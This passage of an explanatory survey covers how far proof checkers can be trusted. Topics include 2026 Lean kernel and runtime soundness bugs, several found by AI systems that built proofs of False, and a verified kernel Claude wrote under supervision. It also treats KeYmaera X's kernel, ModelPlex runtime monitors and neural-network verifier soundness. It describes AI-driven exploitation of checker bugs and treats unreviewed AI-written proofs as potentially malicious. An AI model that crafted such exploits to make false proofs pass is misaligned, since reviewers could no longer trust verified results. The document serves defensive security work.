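A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. It is written in Lean, runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. But its code is ported directly from the C++ kernel, and its documentation on Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* page warns that it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". The port carried over the July bug along with the code for inductive types. Carneiro has been working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, but in July that proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that trying to extend the proof to them would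 have exposed the bug.

### The wider bug hunt

After the Collatz affair, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to examine the Lean kernel, and it found mistakes that led to six fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of these as fixes for soundness bugs and a fourth as a fix for a possible soundness bug. Only one of the bugs, in which the kernel failed to recognise that some types might be propositions, would have survived export and so made comparator give a wrong result when it ran only the official kernel. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of the mistakes.

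On 24 August, De Moura published a second postmortem, which covered the whole bug hunt. Meanwhile, Selsam reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with OpenAI's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them and notes that each requires deliberately constructed input.

One bug was in how the kernel reused earlier results. The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by computation. Its test never equates expressions that differ, but it sometimes misses that two expressions are equal. It may therefore confirm that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c*, yet fail to confirm that *a* equals *c*. The kernel stored its successful results and combined them to conclude that *a* equals *c*. This conclusion was correct, but the kernel's answers could now depend on what it had checked before. A crafted input used this inconsistency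 to obtain a recursion rule that did not match its own type. As with Coq's fast evaluators, the developers had added the faulty code for speed.

Another bug involved the check that prevents users from extracting data from proofs. Lean needs this check because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Suppose that one proof of "some number is less than 2" uses 0 as the number and another uses 1. If a user could extract the number, the two equal proofs would have to give equal numbers, so 0 would equal 1. The check depends on the kernel determining whether something is a proof. When the kernel could not determine this, it treated the thing as not a proof and skipped the check, when it should have rejected the expression.

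The last route went through Lean's runtime and did not depend on the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object to determine when to free its memory. The count had 32 bits, and an attacker could make it wrap around to zero on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The runtime would then free an object that the kernel was still using, and Selsam's models extended this into a proof of False.

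The checkers fared differently on these bugs:

| Fault | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanished argument (July) | Accepted a false proof | Free of this bug, but an old version had another | Had copied the bug |
| Pooled equality results | Accepted a false proof | Rejected it | No report |
| Proof mistaken for data | Accepted a false proof | Accepted it too | Probably free of the bug |
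| Overflowing reference count | Accepted a false proof | Unaffected | Runs on the same runtime |

The third row counts against the idea that independently written checkers fail independently. A single bogus proof got past both the official kernel and nanoda, while the Lean developers believe that lean4lean, the port, does not have the bug. Common ancestry made lean4lean a poor safeguard in July, but common ancestry does not predict every shared fault.

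### Whether the kernel does too much

Two days after the Collatz bug was fixed, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the problem was the design of systems like Lean and Rocq. Paulson, who created Isabelle, admits that it has had soundness bugs too.

Paulson's main complaint is that the Lean and Rocq kernels contain too much, since they have inductive types built in. Users of set theory or the logic of the HOL provers instead assume a handful of basic principles and construct everything else from them. To define a recursive data type, they turn its definition into an operator on sets and take the smallest set that the operator leaves unchanged. To define a recursive function, they find an ordering in which every recursive call gets smaller, then prove by induction that a function with the desired behaviour exists. This is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel,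 so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson notes that pattern matching with recursive functions caused several of Rocq's soundness bugs.

The record from 2026 gives this argument considerable support. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested inductive types, and four of the twelve kernel changes listed for Lean 4.33.0 also concern inductive types. Breitner thinks that the theory of nested types was always plausible and that the risk was in some "hairy bookkeeping", but the kernel's bookkeeping code also has to be trusted.

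Paulson was unsure why type theories like Lean's could not construct inductive types from a simpler base. They largely can. In August, Breitner announced lean-inductive-models, a tool that builds every kind of Lean inductive type out of five basic ones and proves, as ordinary theorems, that the result obeys the expected rules. This doesn't mean Lean can simply delete the code for inductive types from its kernel, because the kernel applies its built-in rules automatically as it computes, while a rule that is only a theorem has to be invoked in a proof. Lean's developers have since begun what they call a renovation of the kernel's logic, partly to make checkers simpler to write.

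Paulson also doubts that storing proofs is worthwhile. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that is towed everywhere in case of a breakdown and then won't start either. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

By the time de Moura's postmortem appeared two days later, there were such cases. Nanoda had caught every mistake in Selsam's first batch, and it later rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the pooled-equality bug. Even in the Collatz case, an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected Kumar's file. Paulson's remark therefore no longer holds as he wrote it, but in all of these cases somebody had gone looking for a kernel bug and then tried the result on nanoda. A case in which a routine second check exposed a false theorem that people had believed would be stronger evidence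 for independent checking, and none of the 2026 bugs provided one.

De Moura's postmortem defends stored proofs on different grounds, without mentioning Paulson. De Moura rejected as misguided some people's proposal to restrict metaprogramming so that nobody could express the Collatz attack. An attacker can bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input unaided and in its own process, and stored proofs make that separation possible.

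The two positions conflict less when we consider who wrote the proof. The type checking that protects an LCF-style kernel works well against an honest author's mistakes, but a hostile program in the same process may be able to corrupt memory and bypass it. The bug of 22 July could defeat a kernel that ran alongside the malicious code, but not one that received only the exported proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for "honest" and "malicious" proofs, and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the malicious ones. Treating them this way is a precaution, since Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, but reviewing millions of lines by hand is not a realistic alternative.

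Paulson's concern about computing resources is valid, and Lean's developers now face the problem themselves. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and another project has passed 50 million. People are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. De Moura acknowledges that the present method of exporting and rechecking everything does not scale to developments of that size.

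### A kernel with a consistency proof

Adding more checkers reduces the risk from programming mistakes but doesn't remove it. By December 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for testing Lean checkers, had 36 checkers. Breitner thought the real remedy was a verified checker.

His first attempt, which he began with Claude on 30 July, was less ambitious. It was a version of nanoda that justified each of its steps in set theory, where every Lean expression corresponded to a set. If the checker simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove that both corresponded to the same set. If it found that an expression had a certain type, it had to prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set. This would have justified each accepted proof individually. The checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, because it had to carry all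 the set-theoretic statements along and repeat checks just to justify its steps.

Con-leche, the kernel that came out of this work, relies on a single proof about the checker itself. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes it as the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Consistency follows because False corresponds to the empty set in such a model, and a proof of False would have to correspond to a member of that set.

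The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm without slowing it down. On an export of all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official Lean kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To guard against faults in them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The translation, con-ron, has a proof that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. That proof relies on Aeneas, a toolchain for translating Rust programs into proof assistants. A fault in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so con-ron should reject a false proof that exploits such a fault to make con-leche accept it.

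Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. With the `--paranoid` option, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron, and a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the people who rushed to check it used con-leche, in a prominent first use of these kernels.

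A reader who relies on con-leche and con-ron still has to trust several things, the first of which is set theory. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so a consistency proof that Lean checks needs an outside assumption, in this case that the set theory behind the model is consistent. It was already known that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent together with infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino, 2026) shows that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Most mathematicians would worry less about this assumption than about any of the software.

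The second is the software each kernel depends on. Con-leche needs a correct Lean compiler and runtime, including the library for very large numbers. Con-ron instead needs a correct Rust compiler and runtime, and its proof also needs Aeneas to translate Rust faithfully. The two kernels share one algorithm and one consistency proof, so their agreement is not evidence that the proof is right.

The third is the official kernel, which checked the consistency proof. Bugs in this kernel prompted the project, and an AI wrote the proof. However, a bug in the kernel matters here only if this particular proof exploits it. The proof is a fixed text whose writing Breitner supervised, and anyone can check it again with nanoda. Before con-leche, every new proof from an untrusted source could have exploited such a bug.

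Verifying lean4lean should eventually provide a second, separately developed proof. In October, de Moura expected it within a few months. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the theory, though nobody had published it.

### Faults in the runtime

A proof about a program usually assumes that the language's runtime is correct, and lean-zip illustrates the risk. Ten AI agents wrote this Lean implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

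kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which Claude attacked a program verified in Lean. The blog's author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executed the program more than 105 million times, and found no memory faults in the verified code.

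AI helped find a bug in the Lean runtime, in the function that reserves memory for arrays of bytes. The function adds 24 bytes of administrative data to the size that the program requests. If the request is the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program writes past the end of them. Bentley's binary search had the same kind of error, because its proof assumed integers of unlimited size. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time, and so potentially every Lean program that handled byte arrays.

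Claude also found a way to crash lean-zip itself with a small file whose header claimed a size of several exabytes. No theorems covered the code that reads those headers. The round-trip theorem applies only to files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it could not have ruled out the crash. Taken alone, that theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, although lean-zip's other proofs cover the compression method.

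A runtime fault can also make a tool falsely report that a proof is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The security company found the cause, a memory fault in the function that extracts substrings, while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The kernel's logic was not at fault. The release that fixed this bug also began requiring a newer version of GMP, an external library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

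### Reading the statement

Even if the kernel, compiler and runtime all work, a user learns only that some formal statement has a proof. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is therefore a solution. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the mistake, but trying to prove a theorem would not reveal a mistake that made it too easy.

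Sometimes the Lean code accompanying a paper proves something other than the paper's main theorem. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. One of those papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary in the paper.

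In other cases, the statement is too long to read easily. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He writes that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since leaving a group off the list would normally make the theorem false. But a proof would not reveal an error that changes the statement's meaning and leaves it true.

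The second question is whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check for a large project. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The other two questions, from *The Footprint Moved* on the website Artificial Wasteland, are whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel also accepts it. The website applied all four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

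## KeYmaera X, a prover for physical systems rebuilt around a small kernel

Between 2007 and 2015, the computer scientist André Platzer and colleagues released three provers in the KeYmaera family, all for nearly the same logic. The three share no code, and their trusted parts differ enormously in size, as Mitsch and Platzer recount in *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (2020). Comparing them is therefore a cleaner way to study how much belongs in a kernel than comparing Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, which implement different logics.

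### Programs that act on physical quantities

A *hybrid system* combines a program, which changes values in separate steps, with physical quantities that change continuously. In a car with cruise control, the computer sets a new acceleration at certain moments, and between these moments the speed and position follow the laws of motion. A safety proof has to cover both the program and the car's motion.

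*Differential dynamic logic* is a language for stating and proving properties of such systems. Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, in *KeYmaera X*, the 2015 paper that introduced the newest prover, give this example:

v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 → [((a := A ∪ a := 0); {p′ = v, v′ = a})*] v ≥ 0

The part before the arrow states the assumptions that the car's speed v is not negative at the start and that the engine's acceleration A is positive. The square brackets contain the system, in which the controller sets the acceleration a to either A or 0 (coasting). The sign ∪ means that either choice is possible. The car then moves for any length of time, while its position p changes at the rate v and its speed at the rate a. The star means that these steps repeat any number of times. The brackets mean that what follows them holds after every possible run, so the whole formula means that the car never rolls backwards.

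If the controller could also brake, by setting a to −B, the formula would be false. The car in the model would slow to a stop and then accelerate backwards, which brakes can't make a real car do. The slides for the same work, *KeYmaera X* (Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), use a braking version that adds the condition v ≥ 0 to the motion, so the model covers the car only while it isn't moving backwards. The condition is realistic, but it makes the formula true almost by assumption. The prover still accepts the formula, and only someone who reads the model will see how little the theorem establishes.

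Users have proved much harder statements with these tools, including properties of the European Train Control System and of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions.

### Side conditions in KeYmaera 3

The developers built the first prover, whose last version is KeYmaera 3, on top of KeY, a prover for Java programs. This quickly gave them a working tool with a good user interface. They also inherited KeY's *taclets*, short templates that describe a pattern in a formula and what to replace it with. KeY automatically applies taclets more generally than they are written, for example when the goal has extra assumptions. This is convenient and harmless for most rules, but it can be unsound for loop rules.

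The usual way to prove something about a loop is to find an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after each repetition and implies the desired result. Suppose that x starts at 0, the loop adds 1 to x, and the proposed invariant is x ≤ 1. This isn't an invariant, because a repetition can take x from 1 to 2. But if the prover keeps the starting assumption x = 0 while it checks the repetition, adding 1 gives only 1, and the check passes. The prover would then accept a false proof that x never exceeds 1. A sound rule therefore needs a side condition requiring the prover to discard assumptions about anything the loop may have changed.

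In KeYmaera 3, the code for this side condition took 788 lines of Java, which Mitsch and Platzer describe as complex. The corresponding code for the main rule about differential equations took 2,413 lines. The templates were a dozen lines each and easy to read, but their soundness depended on the code behind them. In 2015 the developers counted about 66,000 lines that had to be correct, and almost any extension of the prover meant changing some of them.

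The second prover, KeYmaeraD, had only about 7,000 lines of code in total, with its proof rules written directly in the programming language Scala. Its small size did little to protect users, because code anywhere in the program could mark a statement as proved. Users could define new proof rules anywhere in the code. They could also supply a solution to a differential equation, which the prover used without checking.

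### Fixed axioms and one substitution rule

KeYmaera X, also written in Scala, follows the LCF design, in which only the kernel can create a theorem. Its kernel stores the axioms of the logic as plain text, almost as they appear in the published papers. By 2020 it had 54 axioms and five proof rules in the same style. Each axiom is a single formula with placeholder symbols, so the kernel needs no templates.

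KeYmaera X adapts an axiom to a problem by *uniform substitution*, a rule that goes back to the logician Alonzo Church. If a formula is proved, the prover can consistently replace its placeholders with concrete expressions, and the result counts as proved too.

One step from the proof about the car shows how this works. With v ≥ 0 as the invariant, the prover has to show that one round of choosing an acceleration and moving cannot make v negative. The relevant axiom is

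[α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P

This means that P holds after every run of "α or β" exactly if it holds after every run of α and after every run of β. Proof-search code outside the kernel compares the axiom with the goal and proposes replacing α with a := A, β with a := 0, and P with the statement that v ≥ 0 after any period of motion. The kernel carries out the substitution and returns the resulting formula as a theorem. The search code uses this theorem to split the goal into one for the accelerating car and one for the coasting car. A wrong substitution would have produced an error or a true formula that didn't help prove the goal.

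This design puts most side conditions in the substitution rule. The axiom for assignments, [x := f]p(x) ↔ p(f), means that p holds after x takes the value f exactly if p holds of f. *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic (in Isabelle/HOL and Coq)*, a set of slides by Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues, shows how careless replacement goes wrong. If f is x + 1 and p is the property of being different from x, the left side becomes "after adding 1 to x, x is different from x", which is false, while the right side becomes "x + 1 is different from x", which is true. The kernel rejects this substitution because it would introduce x where the program has just changed x. Every axiom goes through the same check, so the developers had to get it right only once.

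The 2015 kernel had about 1,700 lines. Besides axioms and substitution, it contains rules for renaming variables and rules for basic logic, which are included mainly for speed. About 400 tactics are outside the kernel, so a mistake in one of them can only make a proof fail. The tactics automate more than KeYmaera 3 did, but they are less efficient than the older prover's search.

### The line counts of 2015

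Fulton and colleagues presented a comparison of trusted code on 9 August 2015. These are its main entries:

| System | Purpose | Trusted lines |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | General proof assistant | 396 |
| KeYmaera X | Prover for hybrid systems | 1,682 |
| Isabelle/Pure | General proof assistant | 8,113 |
| Coq | General proof assistant | 20,000 |
| PHAVer | Automatic analysis of hybrid systems | 30,000 |
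| KeYmaera 3 | Prover for hybrid systems | 65,989 |
| SpaceEx | Automatic analysis of hybrid systems | 100,000 |
| dReal | Solver for real-number constraints | 50,000 "+ millions" |

According to the slide, the numbers are self-reported estimates and should be treated with caution, since the systems differ in language, style and ability. SpaceEx and PHAVer, for example, compute automatically which states a system can reach. They have no kernel, so all the code that does this counts toward their trusted base. KeYmaera X also has a lot of code for automation, about 64,000 lines in total by 2020, but almost all of it is outside the kernel. Its users often have to supply invariants themselves, so the smaller trusted base comes with more manual work.

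The entries also differ in what they count. The dReal entry seems to include software that dReal depends on, but the KeYmaera X entry leaves out the arithmetic tools that KeYmaera X relies on, as well as another 1,700 lines for reading and printing formulas. The developers justify leaving out the reading and printing code because the prover checks it while running. It prints each formula, reads the printed text back in, and compares the result with the original. The official statement of the theorem is the printed one, which addresses Pollack's worry about parsers. However, the check would still pass if the parser and printer handled a symbol wrongly in the same way.

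Mitsch and Platzer's 2020 count, which included parsing, printing and the connections to outside tools, gave about 7,000 lines for KeYmaera X and 136,000 for KeYmaera 3. The old prover was 39 times as large as the new one by the first count and about 19 times as large by this one. The comparison between the two provers is the most informative in the table because Platzer and colleagues wrote both for the same purpose.

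The kernel has hardly grown since. The KeYmaera X website now gives its size as 2,000 lines, and the release notes for version 4.8 mention that the developers restructured and reviewed it.

### Soundness proofs in Isabelle and Coq

A reader cannot easily tell whether 54 axioms about differential equations are true, even if the code is only two thousand lines long. Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues (2017), in *Formally verified differential dynamic logic*, therefore proved the logic sound in both Isabelle and Coq. They defined what programs and formulas mean, then proved that the axioms are true under those definitions and that substitution and renaming preserve truth. They also wrote small proof checkers inside both systems and proved them sound. The Isabelle version has 14,614 lines, and the Coq version has 9,364 lines of specifications and 16,406 of proofs.

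The work exposed one soundness bug in KeYmaera X, in the rule that renames the variable in an assignment. The logic treats x′, the rate at which x changes, as a variable that a program can read and set. The statement "after x takes the value of x′, x equals x′" is therefore always true. The prover could rename x to y and obtain "after y takes the value of x′, y equals y′", which is false whenever x′ and y′ differ. The kernel should have rejected this renaming because the claim about the outcome mentions x′, but it didn't check for x′ there. No existing proof procedure had relied on the bug, and the developers fixed it. Renaming was also the only part of the kernel without a proof on paper. This suggests that the earlier paper proofs had done much to keep the rest of the kernel sound.

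In both proofs, some axioms were less general than those in KeYmaera X, and neither checker could settle questions of real arithmetic. In Coq, the team also proved only one direction of an axiom for adding an extra equation to a system, because the library lacked the theorem that guarantees differential equations have solutions.

A larger gap is that the proofs cover the logic and checkers written in Isabelle and Coq, but not the Scala program that people run. The attempted proof helped reveal a bug in that program only because it showed which condition was necessary, and somebody could compare that condition with the code. The Scala parser, compiler and runtime also remain trusted. *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems*, a page from KIT, Platzer's present institution, lists a later Isabelle proof for the faster substitution algorithm that the prover now uses, but that proof also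 covers only the algorithm.

Bohrer and colleagues acknowledged that a kernel extracted from these proofs would have a larger trusted base than the original, because it would depend on Isabelle or Coq and on the new definitions. They could not say whether a short unverified kernel or a verified one inside a larger prover is more likely to be correct. They preferred to have both, since a mistake in the logic would then have to go unnoticed in both. That is reasonable for the axioms, but having both does little to catch mistakes in code that only one system contains.

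### Trust in real arithmetic

In the proof about the car, the prover still has to handle the accelerating case. After the car has accelerated for a time t, its speed is v + At, so the prover must check whether v + At ≥ 0 for all v ≥ 0, A > 0 and t ≥ 0. This question is easy, but realistic models lead to questions with many variables, products and powers.

The standard method is *quantifier elimination*, which turns a statement about all or some values of a variable into an equivalent one without that variable. For example, "some real number x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. In principle this decides every such question about real numbers, but it can be very slow, and fast implementations are complicated. KeYmaera X sends the questions to Mathematica or Z3 and accepts their answers as facts.

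This is the main objection to the claim that users need to trust only 2,000 lines. Z3 alone is more than 200 times as large as the kernel, and fuzzers have found hundreds of soundness bugs in it. Many of those bugs were in areas that KeYmaera X doesn't use, such as strings. But products of variables are common in physics, and they were also behind many of the Z3 answers that Philipp's agents could not back with a certificate. Mathematica is commercial software, and outsiders cannot inspect its source code. The arithmetic is also central to what is being proved. Whether a train stops before the end of its track, for example, depends on an inequality between its speed, its brakes and the distance left, and the outside tool decides that inequality. If the tool wrongly returns "true", the kernel will assemble a proof of a false theorem, even if the kernel itself has no bugs.

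The developers have reduced this dependence in several ways. KeYmaera 3 also relied on Mathematica or another library to solve differential equations, whereas KeYmaera X derives the solutions from an axiom, so a wrong solution cannot enter a proof. KeYmaera X uses outside arithmetic tools only at the ends of a proof's branches, after the logical steps are complete. It also stores each arithmetic fact separately, so a user can check it with a second tool and guard against faults that the two tools don't share.

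Certificates would go further. To show that x² + y² is never less than 2xy, for example, a program can write the difference as (x − y)², which cannot be negative. The program may use any numerical method to find suitable squares, and a small checker only has to multiply them out. In 2017 Bohrer and colleagues planned to add such a solver, with a verified checker, and thought it could compete with second-tier methods. A year later, a team that included Bohrer left certificates out of its own system because nobody knew how to make them work on large problems.

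The other approach is to verify the quantifier elimination algorithm itself. Researchers, including Platzer, have since proved several such algorithms correct in Isabelle, one of which handles every formula of real arithmetic. A verified algorithm is not necessarily fast, though, and KeYmaera X uses Mathematica for its speed.

### From a proved model to a running robot

A theorem about a model applies to a real machine only if the machine behaves like the model. *ModelPlex*, part of KeYmaera X, turns the model into conditions that a computer can check while the machine runs. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) explain it in *VeriPhy* using the example of a small robot that must not hit a wall.

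The robot is at distance d from the wall, its top speed is V, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions. The model's controller may choose any speed up to V if d ≥ εV, and otherwise it must stop. With a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and at most 0.2 seconds between decisions, the robot may drive only if it is at least 10 centimetres from the wall. KeYmaera X proves that d never becomes negative.

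The program that steers the robot can be any code, even code that nobody could verify. ModelPlex wraps it in a *sandbox* with two monitors. The first checks each decision against the model. If the program issues a command to drive when the wall is 8 centimetres away, the sandbox stops the robot instead, which the proof has shown to be safe. VerSAILLE, a method for neural controllers, also starts from KeYmaera X proofs.

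The second monitor compares the robot's surroundings with the model. Requiring an exact match would cause constant false alarms, because sensors are never perfectly accurate, so the monitor tests a looser condition that is still enough for the proof. If the robot has driven at 0.5 metres per second for 0.1 seconds, it may travel another 5 centimetres before the next decision is due, so the sensor must show at least that much room. A reading of 4 centimetres means something the model excludes has happened, such as somebody pushing a box towards the robot. The sandbox then raises an alarm, and the robot can try to stop, but the proof no longer guarantees anything.

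ModelPlex generates the monitor for decisions together with a proof in differential dynamic logic, and the kernel checks the proof. An earlier version, for the first KeYmaera, had to collect a proof's unfinished branches and combine them into a condition, and the code that did this was trusted.

VeriPhy turns the sandbox into machine code. Because the model uses real numbers and the processor doesn't, VeriPhy represents each number by two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound, and rounds so that the true value always lies between them. A sum that grows too large becomes "infinity" instead of wrapping around, so the error in Bentley's binary search cannot occur. A comparison can be true, false or unknown. For instance, if x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, the program cannot determine whether x < x + y, since y may be 0. When the check on a decision gives "unknown", the sandbox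 stops the robot. The team proved in Isabelle that a "true" or "false" answer always holds for the real numbers too. CakeML, the verified compiler also used for cake_lpr, then translates the sandbox into machine code.

VeriPhy also removes most of the need to trust KeYmaera X. The team made the prover export its proofs and extended the 2017 Isabelle work into a verified checker for them. The robot's safety proof has about 200,000 steps, and checking proofs of that size inside Isabelle would have taken days. The team therefore translated the checker by hand into HOL4 and compiled it with CakeML, and the compiled checker took 6.5 seconds. A logical error now goes unnoticed only if both KeYmaera X and the checker miss it. The checker does not protect against arithmetic errors, because its soundness theorem assumes that all the arithmetic answers are right.

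The team says it also trusts the cores of Isabelle and HOL4 (about 12,000 lines together), the manual translation between them, the parser for exported proofs, and the isolation that keeps the steering program from overwriting the sandbox's memory. This is a long list for a robot with one sensor and one safety rule, but most of the items are either widely used general-purpose software or code short enough for a person to read.

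The remaining assumptions are about the physical world. The model lets the robot change speed instantly, which the team considers acceptable because this robot is slow relative to how hard it can brake. A heavier or faster robot would need a different model and a new proof. About 150 lines of HOL4 describe how the sensors, motors and steering program should behave, and whoever builds the robot must supply drivers that match this description. The proof about the compiled program also assumes that every sensor reading is exact, although intervals could in principle represent sensor error. The second monitor can catch a reading that contradicts the model, but it has no other source to check the reading against. If the sensor always reported the wall as 20 centimetres farther away than it was, the robot could pass every check and still hit the wall.

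## Wrong answers from neural network verifiers

ModelPlex checks a steering program's commands one at a time, so nobody has to prove anything about the program itself. When the program is a neural network, tools called neural network verifiers can try to prove properties of it in advance. A neural network is a long calculation that repeatedly multiplies numbers by fixed *weights*, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function. The most common function, *ReLU*, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. Running a network takes little code, but training may produce millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what the network will do.

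Neural network verifiers mostly prove that a network's output satisfies a linear condition for every input in a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each input number. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the box might contain every image in which no pixel differs from a given picture of a 7 by more than 2%, and the condition might be that the score for "7" stays above the score for every other digit. The tool returns either a counterexample, which is an input in the box that breaks the condition, or "unsat", which means that no counterexample exists and which the user has to trust. Such a proof covers a single run of the network, while other tools also model the car or aircraft that the network controls.

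### Bounds and case splits

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1. It computes ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y) + 0.25, and the verifier has to show that the result is always positive.

The simplest method passes lower and upper limits through the network step by step. The first ReLU gives a value between 0 and 2 and the second a value between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75. This limit is too low to prove the property because it combines the first ReLU's lowest value, which occurs when x is 0, with the second's highest value, which occurs when x is 1.

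*Linear bound propagation* tracks how each value depends on the inputs. Since x + y is never negative, the first ReLU is simply x + y. The second has a kink in the middle of its range, so the tool replaces it with a straight line that never lies below it, (x − y + 1)/2. The output is then at least x/2 + 3y/2 − 0.25, which gives a lower bound of −0.25, closer but still not positive.

*Branch and bound* splits the problem at the kink. If x ≥ y, the second ReLU equals x − y and the output is 2y + 0.25. If x < y, the second ReLU is 0 and the output is x + y + 0.25. The output is at least 0.25 in both cases, which completes the proof. A network with thousands of ReLUs may need an enormous number of splits, so developers put most of their effort into tighter bounds.

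α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 editions of the annual competition VNN-COMP, combines these methods. The competition's report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), describes its parts. The α refers to the adjustable slopes of the straight lines, which the tool tunes to get the best bound, and the β to a method of feeding the case splits back into the bounds. The bounds come from a library called auto_LiRPA. It runs on PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, and on CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. For smaller networks α,β-CROWN can also turn the question into an optimisation problem, and on some benchmarks it needs the commercial solver Gurobi.

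A "verified" answer depends on auto_LiRPA having a correct rule for every type of layer in the network. It also depends on the code that tracks the cases, since one forgotten case is enough for a false proof, and on the arithmetic of PyTorch, CUDA and the graphics card. If Gurobi settled part of the question, its result must be correct too. Tuning the slopes and choosing which ReLU to split do not affect soundness; every permitted slope, for example, gives a valid bound. An LCF-style prover would keep such choices outside its kernel, but a bound-propagation tool searches and proves in the same calculation, and its user sees only the final answer.

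The code that parses the property to be verified must also be trusted. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for properties, had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser, so every team wrote its own, and the tools accepted subtly different inputs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with parsers for use in several programming languages.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

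In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. No participant had a counterexample to any of them, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) use this case in *SoundnessBench* to explain that ordinary benchmarks are bad at testing soundness because nobody knows the right answers to the hard problems. They therefore trained networks to have counterexamples that they had chosen themselves.

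A planted counterexample is useful only if the verifier's initial search misses it. Many verifiers begin with an *adversarial attack*, a quick search that starts from random points in the box and repeatedly moves in the direction that most reduces the correct label's lead. If this search succeeds, the tool reports the counterexample and never runs the proof code, where the bug might be.

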